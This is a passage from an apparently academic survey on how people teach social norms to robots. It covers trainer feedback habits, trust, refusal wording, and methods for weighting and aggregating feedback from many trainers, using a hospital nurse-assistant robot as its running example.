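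## How people teach norms, and what teaching does to them

Different learning algorithms work best with different kinds of trainers. TAMER suits someone who always judges an action the same way, and policy shaping suits someone whose mistakes are random. Real trainers often judge the same action inconsistently and make mistakes that aren't random.

In studies from the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people training a simulated robot gave more rewards than punishments. They used rewards to guide the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. For example, a nurse might press "good" as the robot turns towards Ms. Jones' door, meaning "yes, now announce yourself". TAMER would treat the press as a reward for the turn, so the robot might learn to approach doors without learning what to do there.

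Trainers also differ in how much they reward and punish, which affects what their silence means. If a nurse praises most good behaviour, her silence suggests that the robot did something wrong, but if she comments only on mistakes, it means that the robot did nothing wrong. TAMER learns nothing from silence in either case.

Training people to teach robots can help. Cakmak and Thomaz compared everyday people with a theoretically optimal trainer and found that people taught a robot inefficiently in several respects. They taught much faster when they followed the optimal strategy, although some parts of it were more intuitive than others. A hospital could brief its nurses on such a strategy, but it could not brief every visitor who might correct the robot.

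### Instructing and evaluating

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, Chi and Malle (2023) studied how people teach norms when they can choose their method. Participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct it or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it had learned so far. As the robot made fewer inappropriate proposals, participants instructed it less often.

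*When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023) reports that trust also influenced the choice. Two nurses who have watched the same robot may therefore teach it differently if one trusts it more. The 89.5% figure shows that most people will use both methods when a program offers both, but not how often they would choose either if they could also demonstrate the behaviour or explain the norm.

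*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at how a robot's mistakes change the way people teach it. Participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two videos the arm added the right ingredient. In the other four it missed a cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, dropped onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. Participants gave between one and five pieces of feedback on each video and marked which part of the video each piece concerned.

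One group of 32 people had to either evaluate the robot with "good" or "bad" or instruct it with a command such as "move to left" or "open gripper". They mostly evaluated successes and instructed after errors. They also spent longer on errors and marked shorter parts of the video, especially when they considered the error severe. The other 30 people typed whatever they liked. Like the first group, they wrote more about errors and tended to mark shorter parts of the video, but they didn't spend longer on errors, and the severity of the error made less difference.

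The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants rated this error the worst, yet they used "bad" more often for it than for the others. One explained that the robot moved correctly but lacked a concept, which is hard to teach with movement commands. The same could happen with norms. If a robot read a patient's chart aloud to a visitor, a nurse who could only give movement commands such as "move left" or press "bad" would have to press "bad", with no way to mention privacy.

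Free text did not solve this problem. Many participants pointed out a mistake without saying how to correct it, for example by writing that dishwasher pods don't belong in a salad. A few encouraged the robot after it failed to grasp the tomatoes, writing comments like "you'll get it next time". A program that counted friendly words as approval would reinforce the failure. Because the videos were recorded in advance and the robot never improved, the study shows how people react to single errors but not how their teaching changes over weeks on a ward.

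### Different scores for the same mistake

Even consistent trainers may disagree about how bad a mistake is. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player must find three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. The researchers used boards with only one solution and chose the robot's wrong answers in advance.

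There are two sensible ways to give partial credit. A trainer can count how many of the robot's cards belong to the solution, *c*, or how many of the four features satisfy the rules, *f*. Georgiou and colleagues fitted an equation to each participant's scores:

score = b₀ + b₁ × c + b₂ × f

The equations explained 84% of the variation on average. Nine people's scores depended significantly only on *c*, seven people's only on *f*, and twenty people's on both. Suppose one trainer's score is 1 + 3*c* and another's is 2 + 2*f*. Both give a perfect answer 10. If the robot picks two cards from the solution but satisfies none of the features (*c* = 2, *f* = 0), the first trainer gives it 7 and the second gives it 2.

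The researchers then used each person's equation to score millions of simulated moves and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the solution 62.9% of the time on average, but individual results ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Participants who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not produce significantly better networks.

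These were simulations of a card game, so the size of the gap may not carry over to norms. But people teaching norms can also give partial credit in different ways. If the robot announces itself so loudly that it wakes Ms. Jones, one nurse may give it a high score for remembering to speak and another a low score for waking her. Both nurses know the norm and apply it consistently, but the robot would learn different things from their scores.

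### Trust and the illusion of learning

Teaching also changes how people see the robot. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to teach a virtual robot interactively or, as a comparison, to supervise it. The robot was learning norms in a healthcare setting, and the researchers controlled its performance so that it improved from frequent mistakes to almost none. Over 15 trials, participants reported how much they trusted it.

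The interactive trainers lost less trust in the robot than the supervisors did when it made early mistakes. They also came to trust it more on additional tasks and credited themselves more for its improvement. This was true even when the robot learned slowly.

For a hospital, this suggests that involving nurses in a robot's training could keep them from giving up on it if it starts badly. However, in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect that as robots spread, people will be more likely to supervise them and correct their mistakes than to teach them directly. Involvement alone may also not be enough. In a controlled study for a thesis on teachable robots, Tarakli (2026) found that people invested more of themselves when they were more involved in teaching, but that whether they viewed the robot positively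 depended strongly on its behaviour and transparency.

Higher trust is useful only if the robot is trustworthy. In Chi and Malle's experiment, the researchers controlled the robot's progress, so the trainers' belief that their teaching caused it is poor evidence that it did. Trust that extends to additional tasks is a particular concern with norms, because norms depend so much on context. For example, a nurse who has taught the robot to enter rooms politely has no reason to think it will keep a diagnosis confidential.

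*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers to compare when robots learn with when their trainers think they do. Some robots in these studies did not learn at all during the interaction, but their scripted movements and glances convinced people that they did. People exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help the robot, which had no effect on its later behaviour. Other robots started learning only after collecting all the demonstrations. In one such study, trainers repeated themselves, took longer and had a higher mental workload than trainers whose robot learned along the way and asked for examples.

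The opposite error can occur when a robot learns from every correction but its trainer can't tell until its behaviour changes. Suppose the robot uses the simplified weighted update for norms, in which each answer moves an interval a tenth of the way towards that answer. A nurse tells it to announce itself, sees no difference at the next door and repeats the correction. Five repetitions would raise the lower bound from 0 to 0.41, just as corrections from five different people would, so the interval would overstate agreement on the ward.

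Dallas and colleagues drew their papers from a single reference list and call the work preliminary, so we can't tell from the review how common such misunderstandings are, but it does show that responsive behaviour is not a reliable sign of learning. A robot that nods at every correction should therefore make clear whether and when it will use the correction.

### When the robot's questions change the norm

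Besides affecting how people teach, a robot may also affect the norms they hold. In experiments published in 2019, Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found that when a robot asked a clarifying question about an immoral request, people saw the requested act as less wrong.

A likely reason is that asking about a detail of a request implies agreement with the rest. Suppose a visitor asks the nurse assistant to read out "the chart", and there are two charts on the trolley. If the robot asks "Do you mean Ms. Jones' chart or Mr. Lee's?", it implies that it is willing to read out either one. But in many systems, one part of the program interprets a request before another checks whether the action is allowed, so the robot could ask its question and then refuse.

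People who feel less strongly that something is wrong won't necessarily do it, and a brief experiment can't establish how long the change would last. But if a robot learns by asking, even a small effect could start a cycle. If its questions made reading out charts seem more acceptable, people would later give it more lenient answers. The robot would then record a weaker prohibition, consider the action more often and ask about it again. In its records, this would look like a change in the community's views.

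Robots still need to ask questions, since several proposals for learning norms depend on it. Asking "Would it be wrong to read this chart to you?" implies less willingness than asking which chart to read, but it still suggests that the matter is open, so a robot should not ask it when it already has a rule against doing so. If the robot is unsure, it should ask a supervisor instead of the visitor, who wants a particular answer.

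For ambiguous requests, the remedy is to check the norms first. Jackson and Williams later showed that a robot needs moral information before it responds to an ambiguity, according to Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. A robot could do this in four steps:

1. List the things the request might mean.
2. Check each of them against its prohibitions.
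3. If all of them are forbidden, refuse and name the norm.
4. If some are allowed, ask only about those.

With the two charts, the robot would stop at step 3 and never ask which one the visitor meant.

### How to refuse

To compare ways of wording a refusal, Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which an actor asked a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. The requests therefore varied in how wrong they were and how hard they were for the robot to carry out. After each of three requests, participants saw four refusals and picked the one they preferred.

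| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 (45%) |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 (43%) |
| No reason | 20 (7%) |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 (4%) |

Participants wanted the robot to give a moral reason for refusing in 89% of cases, regardless of what was in the cup or how difficult the action was. They disagreed about whether the robot should also mention its limitations. Some thought this weakened the moral reason, since how accurately the robot can throw should not decide whether it throws coffee at someone. Others thought it would discourage the person from asking again. Participants considered even the mildest request fairly wrong, so the results may not apply to minor breaches of etiquette.

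The tone of a robot's refusal also affects how people judge it. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found in *What a Thing to Say!* that people judged direct, formal refusals more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal ones. But *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) cites an experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams in which people viewed robots less favourably when the harshness of their response did not match the severity of the violation. A robot that stores a norm only as "forbidden" therefore can't word a refusal well, because it also needs the norm's deontic force, meaning how strongly the norm forbids the action.

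A robot can also justify a refusal by appealing to its role instead of a rule. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*. The nurse assistant could say that reading out a chart would violate a patient's privacy, or that a good nurse assistant would not do it. Wen, Han and Williams later found that the kind of moral content people prefer depends on the context.

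These studies mostly measured which refusals people liked or considered appropriate, not whether a refusal preserves people's sense that the act is wrong, a sense the clarifying question had weakened. Hanson and colleagues also cite evidence that meeting people's expectations of politeness can reinforce sexist stereotypes, so a robot that adjusted its refusals to win approval might learn those stereotypes too. Naming the norm in a direct refusal is a reasonable choice on present evidence, but researchers still need to test its effect on the norm itself.

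### What a learning algorithm needs

A learning algorithm should estimate each trainer's habits instead of giving every signal a fixed meaning. Suppose a nurse is generous with praise and usually gives an instruction when the robot is wrong. The robot could describe her with probabilities like these, which are invented for illustration:

| What the nurse does | If the action was right | If it was wrong | Chance that it was right |
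|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Disapproves | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gives an instruction | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Says nothing | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

The last column applies Bayes' rule, assuming right and wrong are equally likely beforehand. For approval, it is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.25) = 0.72. One approval and one disapproval would leave a probability of 0.34, whereas they cancel out in the basic policy-shaping formula. The nurse's decision to instruct is also informative, whatever the instruction is. Hsiung and colleagues cite earlier work by Jeon and colleagues that treats the choice of feedback type as evidence in this way, but note that it assumes people choose approximately rationally, which real trainers may not always do.

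The robot could estimate these probabilities from the nurse's reactions to actions covered by well-established norms. It would have to keep updating them, because the trainers in Chi and Malle's study changed their methods as the robot improved. If the nurse stops giving instructions, the robot may have learned the norm, or she may trust it more. Silence is even harder to interpret in long public deployments, where people tend to give less feedback over time.

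Scores need a similar adjustment. The algorithm could fit an equation to each trainer's scores, as Georgiou and colleagues did, to find out what that person gives credit for. It could also ask for separate scores, for example for whether the robot announced itself and how loudly it spoke, but this would take more of the trainer's time. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) lists simplicity as an advantage of evaluation, but adds that evaluation often gives too little specific guidance. A compromise would be to ask for separate scores only when two trainers score the same action very differently.

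When a trainer reports a mistake, the robot should let them explain why it was wrong as well as suggest a better movement. It should record encouragement separately from approval, and let trainers mark guidance about the next action so that it isn't counted as praise for the last one. If the same person repeats a correction, the robot should check whether it failed to act on the first one before treating the repetition as new evidence. It could also tell the trainer what has changed, for example by saying "I'll announce myself at open doors too."

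Trust in the robot and effort spent teaching it cannot replace a test of what it has learned. Before it works alone, someone other than its trainers should check its behaviour in contexts the training did not cover. The hospital should also keep the judgements it collected before the robot arrived and occasionally survey people who have never dealt with the robot. If the trainers become more lenient about reading out charts while these people do not, the robot's questions may be part of the reason.

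## Many trainers and one learner

Nurses, doctors, patients and visitors may all correct the same robot, and few of them will know what the others have taught it. Even if everyone means well, their combined feedback can go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | Example at Ms. Jones' door | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A nurse presses "good" when she meant "bad". | Collect more answers and give accurate trainers more weight |
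| Different standards | One nurse scores an ordinary announcement 9 out of 10, another 5. | Compare each score with that trainer's usual scores |
| Different moments | A visitor praises the knock when the robot is already inside. | Ask trainers which action they mean |
| Unequal participation | One nurse gives more feedback than everyone else on the ward together. | Limit how much one person's feedback counts |
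| Shifting standards | Staff like the announcement at first and later find it tiresome. | Give recent feedback more weight |
| Copying | A trainee repeats whatever the senior nurse says. | Collect answers separately |

Some systems assume these problems don't arise. For example, Alkoby and colleagues assume that a team's members share one consistent view of its norms. Most algorithms for several trainers deal mainly with errors, and correcting errors can leave the other faults in place.

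Trainers with different standards can mislead a robot even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose one nurse's scores average 8 and another's average 3. The first sees the robot enter silently and gives it 6, and the second hears it announce itself and gives it 5. The raw scores favour silent entry. Subtracting each nurse's average gives −2 for silent entry and +2 for the announcement, which ranks them correctly. But this correction assumes that both nurses have seen equally good behaviour overall. If the second nurse works nights, when the robot does worse, her low average partly reflects the robot's behaviour rather than her standards.

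### Cobot and its 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is an online community, founded in 1990, whose members communicate by text in virtual rooms. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a software agent that joined the community in September 1999. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. At first it only responded to users, for example by reporting who talked to whom most often. In May 2000 the researchers let it act on its own initiative and learn from users' reactions.

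Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a conversation in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It could also start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in. Any user could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command, and it counted virtual hugs and spankings as weaker signals. Cobot attributed all feedback to the most recent of its nine actions. This introduced errors because some users were reacting to its replies to their questions, and those replies were not part of the learning.

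Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected a few users to do much of the training and did not want those users' tastes to dominate. As they expected, a few users did much of the training. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of these, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

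Cobot's learning reflected this imbalance. The average user gave feedback about 12 times, little more than once per available action, and for most users Cobot's policy stayed close to choosing at random. For User M, who liked roll calls, Cobot learned to choose them with a probability of 0.99. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times and preferred comments about the room, it learned to make them with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When either user arrived, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards their preferences, and it shifted back when they left. A few users' preferences also depended on the situation. For example, one user especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several.

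Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, but this may not mean that learning failed, because Users M and S gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was doing more of what they liked. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding good behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. They also suspect that tastes changed, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and often tired of features they had once enjoyed. Akalin and Loutfi attribute fading feedback to boredom and fatigue instead.

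If nurses have stopped commenting because they are satisfied, the robot should carry on, but if they have given up on it, it needs to find out why. Total approval doesn't show which has happened. The researchers instead checked whether Cobot's policy for each user matched what that user had rewarded. A hospital could do the same, and occasionally ask its quieter trainers whether they are still satisfied.

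Separate policies worked for Cobot because it was learning preferences. Playing more word games when someone who enjoys them is present does no harm. A norm has to hold regardless of who is present, so a robot should not start reading charts aloud whenever a curious visitor walks in. The robot could keep separate policies for matters of taste, such as how much to chat, but it needs a way to pool feedback about norms.

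### Strangers who trained simulated robots

Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont pooled its trainers' feedback. It broadcast simulated robots on Twitch, a live-video site, where viewers typed commands into the chat and judged how well the robots obeyed. The group ran three public deployments.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 days | 31 days | Over 9 months |
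| Participants | 424 | 550 | 1,058, of whom 827 judged robots |
| Different commands | 266 | 516 | 641 |
| Feedback | 7,503 yes-or-no verdicts | 12,247 yes-or-no verdicts and 4,982 likes or dislikes | Feedback on 28,409 pairs of robots |

*Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes the first deployment, in which each robot made random movements for 30 seconds. Every three minutes, the command that viewers had typed most often became the new command. Viewers then typed whether the robot was obeying, and 28% of their verdicts were positive. The most popular command was "jump".

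The robots did not learn during the broadcast, but afterwards the researchers trained neural networks to predict viewers' verdicts on "jump" from the robots' touch sensors. The networks predicted verdicts on new attempts better than when the researchers shuffled the verdicts. Viewers also tended to approve more of robots that spent less time touching the ground. Their feedback was therefore consistent enough for a program to learn from, even though they were strangers who had never agreed on a definition of jumping.

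Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017), in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, evolved robots with ten kinds of body by replacing those that viewers rated poorly with slightly altered copies of higher-rated ones. The robots did not come to obey more commands over the month. The researchers think the main reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning one thing erases another. Robots that had evolved to obey one command could die out as soon as viewers judged them on the next. A robot that kept a single running total of approval might lose norms in a similar way. If nurses praised it for speaking up at doors, for example, it could forget to be quiet at night.

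The second deployment shows several of the other faults. In the chat log, two users disagreed about whether a robot was running. One voted no because it was only walking, and the other voted yes because that was how he ran. Mahoor and colleagues also saw users correct and copy each other. The screen displayed the current count of yes and no votes, so people could see how others had voted before deciding. It also listed the most active users, who earned a point for every command or verdict regardless of quality. This may have encouraged people to vote often rather than carefully.

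In 2015 the video also reached viewers 10 to 20 seconds late, so the next robot had often started before a verdict on the last one arrived. The researchers gave the robots different colours and asked viewers to type the colour with each verdict, but Mahoor and colleagues report that votes could still go to the wrong robot. In the third deployment, each of the ten robots had its own colour, and none could reappear until three other rounds had passed. On a ward, a trainer could similarly say "the knock was good" instead of just "good".

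For that third deployment, described in *Crowd grounding*, Matthews and Bongard (2020) showed people two robots at a time and asked which obeyed better. Half of the people who judged robots gave six verdicts or fewer, while one person gave 3,963, about an eighth of the total. The program showed more than two million pairs, but only about 1.2% received any feedback. Robots from longer-surviving lineages received slightly better feedback, but the correlation was only 0.13, which is weak evidence that the crowd improved the robots at all.

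One likely reason is that the crowd spread its feedback over too many commands. Matthews and Bongard also asked whether robots performed similarly on commands with similar meanings, such as "dance" and "dancing". They found no relationship across all pairs of commands, but a modest one among pairs with plenty of feedback. A ward would probably have the same problem, because staff would correct the robot's announcements every day but its handling of charts only rarely. Feedback would then be scarcest for some of the most serious norms.

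### Weighting the answers

The simplest way to combine trainers' judgements is to take a majority vote, but this wastes information if some trainers are more accurate than others. Suppose a trainer who is right 90% of the time approves of an action, while two trainers who are each right 60% of the time disapprove. A majority vote rejects the action.

To take accuracy into account, the robot can calculate the odds that the action is right, assuming that right and wrong were equally likely beforehand. The first trainer's approval is nine times as likely if the action is right as if it is wrong, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Each disapproval is 1.5 times as likely if the action is wrong, because 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The combined odds are:

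9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 9 / 2.25 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%, so the robot should accept the action. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses the same multiplication to extend the policy-shaping formula from one trainer to many.

Taking logarithms turns the calculation into a weighted vote:

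weight = log(reliability / (1 − reliability))

Here, reliability is the probability that the trainer is right. The first trainer's weight is about 5.4 times each of the others', so it takes six trainers who are right 60% of the time to outvote the first. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the robot treats their approval as disapproval. A robot can therefore trust a trainer, ignore them or reverse their answers. These are the three options in the title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which is about learning from several experts.

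### Estimating reliability from agreement

In practice, the robot isn't told that one trainer is right 90% of the time, and it has no correct answers to check against. But it can often estimate each trainer's reliability from how often the trainers agree. Two trainers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the 90% trainer and a 60% trainer agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of questions, while the two 60% trainers agree on 52%.

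To reverse the calculation, the robot doubles each agreement rate and subtracts 1. This gives 0.16 for each pair that includes the first trainer and 0.04 for the other pair. It then multiplies the first trainer's two results, divides by the third and takes the square root:

√(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

The result equals twice the trainer's reliability minus 1, so the reliability is 0.9. The robot has identified its best trainer without having the correct answer to any question.

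This requires a lot of data. With 100 shared questions, chance alone can easily shift an agreement rate by five percentage points, which is more than the difference between 52% and the 50% expected from guessing. The three trainers would also agree exactly as often if they were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. The robot can rule this out only by assuming that most trainers are right more often than wrong.

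For larger groups, many programs use a method that goes back to Dawid and Skene's work in 1979:

1. Give all trainers the same weight and estimate which actions are right.
2. Estimate each trainer's reliability from how well their answers match those estimates.
3. Recalculate which actions are right, using the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies an iterative method of this kind to people who rate language models' responses. The method estimates how often each person gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is correct, rather than a single reliability for each person. This would help with lenient trainers. Suppose a nurse approves of 95% of right actions and 50% of wrong ones. Her approval roughly doubles the odds that an action is right, but her disapproval divides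 them by ten.

### Shared mistakes and lone experts

All of this depends on trainers making their mistakes independently. Suppose the 90% trainer approves of an action and six 60% trainers disapprove. The odds that the action is right are 9 / 1.5⁶, or 0.79, so the robot rejects it. But if five of the six copied the sixth, their six answers provide only as much evidence as one. The odds should then be 9 / 1.5 = 6, an 86% probability that the action is right.

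Estimating reliability from agreement makes this worse. Two independent trainers who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions, but if one copies the other, they agree on all of them. If a program assumes the trainers are independent, perfect agreement implies that both are nearly always right, so the program gives them large weights. Nurses who trained together and learned the same mistake would have a similar effect. Hiding other people's answers until a trainer has responded would reduce copying, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that trainers already share.

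The method can also penalise a minority for being right. Suppose nine nurses hear the robot announce itself softly to Ms. Jones. Seven approve, and two disapprove because they know she is hard of hearing. If each nurse has a reliability of 60%, the odds in favour of the soft announcement are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, a probability of 88%. The program then gives the two nurses less weight because they disagreed with the estimate. If this happens often enough, the program may start to reverse their answers. In this example the majority is wrong about a fact, but when people disagree because their values differ, there may be no error to correct.

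Changing norms cause a related problem. If the hospital decides that robots should no longer speak at night, the first nurse to teach the new norm will contradict what the robot was taught before. A program that weights trainers by how well they agree with earlier answers will give her answer less weight, although she is the only trainer who is up to date. A supervisor therefore needs a way to tell the robot that a rule has changed.

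An alternative is to compare each person's answers with one another. *RobotEQ 3.0* shows respondents some scenes twice and estimates the quality of their answers by checking whether they choose the same actions. This identifies careless people without penalising those who disagree with the majority, which suits a dataset about personal preferences. But it misses people who are consistently wrong, such as a nurse who always forgets that Ms. Jones is hard of hearing.

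A robot that can choose its own teachers may also value consistency too highly. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), learning programs overwhelmingly chose teachers who gave low but consistent rewards over those who offered substantially higher ones. This preference could be useful if the consistent teacher is a careful nurse, but a trainer who presses "good" every time is also consistent.

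### Tests with simulated trainers

Yamagata and colleagues tested reliability weights in a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, who labelled actions as right or wrong. The trainers were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and each gave feedback a fifth of the time. The program learned all eight reliabilities correctly. It also played better than a program that learned without trainers and one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time. In separate tests with one trainer, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the program learned to reverse the unreliable trainer's answers. In principle, this also protects it against people who mislead it on purpose.

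However, the program estimates each trainer's reliability by comparing their feedback with the policy it is learning from the game's rewards, not with other trainers' feedback. This worked in the test because the simulated trainers had learned from those same rewards, but it could fail badly for norms. Suppose the robot's only other reward is for speed, and a nurse keeps telling it to stop and announce itself. Her feedback contradicts what the robot has learned from its rewards, so the program may treat her as unreliable and eventually do the opposite of what she says. Yamagata and colleagues recommend checking the reward function as well as the trainer when a trainer's estimated reliability is low, and this check is essential for a robot that is learning norms.

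*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does rely on agreement. Its simulated trainers choose the better of two short clips of a robot's behaviour. The program records which trainers tend to make the same choices and uses the overall pattern of agreement to give each trainer a weight, much as in the three-trainer calculation. It then adds up the weighted votes on each pair of clips and learns a reward function from the results.

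The researchers simulated 100 crowds of each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), in which most trainers were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It also beat the most accurate trainer in nearly all crowds. The advantage was larger when trainers differed more in accuracy.

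Chhan and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk or run to test whether a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy affects learning. In one crowd, weighting the trainers' judgements reduced errors by about four percentage points compared with majority voting, and the robots learned better with weighting in all three tasks. The difference in learning was small with another crowd, for which the two methods were about equally accurate. Weighting is therefore most useful where skill varies widely, as it would among a ward's senior nurses, trainees and visitors.

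The weights can also show that a crowd contains two groups. In one test, 11 trainers wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the groups clearly. Later the robot became good at both, so the two groups chose the same clips and the weights no longer separated them. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff agree should therefore ask about cases in which the robot can't satisfy everyone, such as whether to wake a patient for her medicine.

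In a larger test, with 110 trainers in one group and 40 in the other, the program identified the groups from their choices alone. When it pooled each group's answers separately, about 1% of the minority's pooled answers were wrong, and none of the majority's were. But the method assumes that most of the crowd has the same goal, and it requires every trainer to answer every question, which few real crowds would do. In the last Twitch deployment, nearly 99% of the pairs of robots received no feedback.

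*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) presents a newer method that makes better use of scarce feedback. It estimates the trainers' reliabilities and the best actions together, starting from what the program has learned from other rewards. After each round, the program asks for feedback only on the actions it is least sure about. In preliminary tests with simulated feedback, the method sped up learning in most tasks and outperformed the comparison methods at controlling the blood sugar of simulated patients with diabetes. On a ward, fewer questions might keep trainers from tiring. However, the program would not ask about an action it was wrongly confident in, so staff would still need a way to correct the robot unprompted.

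### Physical robots and fleets

Crowds have also taught physical robots, though mostly tasks rather than norms. MIT News describes how researchers used a method called HuGE to train robot arms to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects, with feedback from 109 non-experts in 13 countries. Popular Science's *This Robot Learns By Asking Strangers On The Internet* reports on a University of Washington project in which Mechanical Turk workers showed a robot how to build things such as turtles out of blocks. Some of the designs were poor, so the researchers had the workers rate one another's. In both projects, strangers could easily recognise success, but it is harder to tell from a distance whether a robot has behaved properly at a bedside.

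A hospital with many robots could let them share what they learn. If each of 20 robots receives five corrections a week, together they receive 100. Anetsberger and Bongard similarly suggested in 2016 that one robot could use its model of the crowd to predict how people would react to another, so that people would not have to judge every robot.

The 2017 deployment suggests that such sharing has limits. Mahoor and colleagues trained a separate program for each of eight body types to predict viewers' verdicts on the commands "move" and "stop". For seven of them, the predictions were better than in a comparison with shuffled verdicts, but accuracy varied considerably between bodies. The cause is unclear, though viewers may have found it easier to agree about some bodies than others. Norms may also depend on the body. People might let a small delivery robot pass close to a bed but object if a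 tall one did.

Robots that share conclusions can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a nurse corrects one robot, which passes the norm on to two others, and both of those pass it on to a fourth. The fourth robot has heard the norm from two sources, although only one person taught the norm. If it estimates reliability from agreement, it will also rate those sources as unusually reliable. Olson and Forbus's theory requires that a repeated statement not count as new evidence, but a robot can follow that rule only if it knows where each statement came from.

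The robots should therefore share the original judgements, each labelled with the trainer, time, ward and type of robot. This would let them discard duplicates and estimate a trainer's reliability from everything that person has taught the fleet. The hospital would have to restrict access to these records, since they would show which nurses corrected the robots and when. A norm from another ward could start with a low reliability weight, because it may be a local convention. For example, if robots on other wards have learned not to announce themselves at night, Ms. Jones' robot could ask a night nurse whether the same applies on her ward.

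## When trainers disagree about values

Estimating trainers' reliability helps a robot when they want the same thing and some of them make mistakes, but not when they hold different norms. Suppose 100 trainers are teaching a hospital robot how to bring medicine to a patient who may be asleep. The robot can enter quietly (Q), knock and wait (K), or leave the medicine outside (L). Sixty trainers think mainly of the patient's sleep and rank the options Q, K, L. The other forty think mainly of privacy and rank them K, L, Q.

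To turn these rankings into one decision, the hospital needs an aggregation rule, and common rules give different answers:

| Aggregation rule | Count | Winner | What the forty get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Q 60, K 40, L 0 | Q | Their last choice |
| Most wins in one-to-one contests | Q 2, K 1, L 0 | Q | Their last choice |
| Points (2, 1 and 0) | K 140, Q 120, L 40 | K | Their first choice |
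| Fewest last places | K 0, Q 40, L 60 | K | Their first choice |
| First choice of a trainer drawn at random | Q 60%, K 40% | Varies | Their first choice 40% of the time |

The points rule, also called the Borda count, looks like a fair compromise here because nobody ranks knocking last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the rule favours broadly accepted options over divisive ones. Critics reply that it can favour bland options for the same reason.

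Knocking wins only because L is on the list. Without L, a trainer's first choice gets one point and the second gets none, so Q wins by 60 to 40, although no trainer has changed their mind. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore decide the result. Suppose the hospital replaces L with a second version of knocking, such as knocking twice, and everyone ranks it just below K. The scores are the same as before, so knocking wins again.

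Counting only first choices has the opposite weakness, which is that an option can lose if it is split into similar ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

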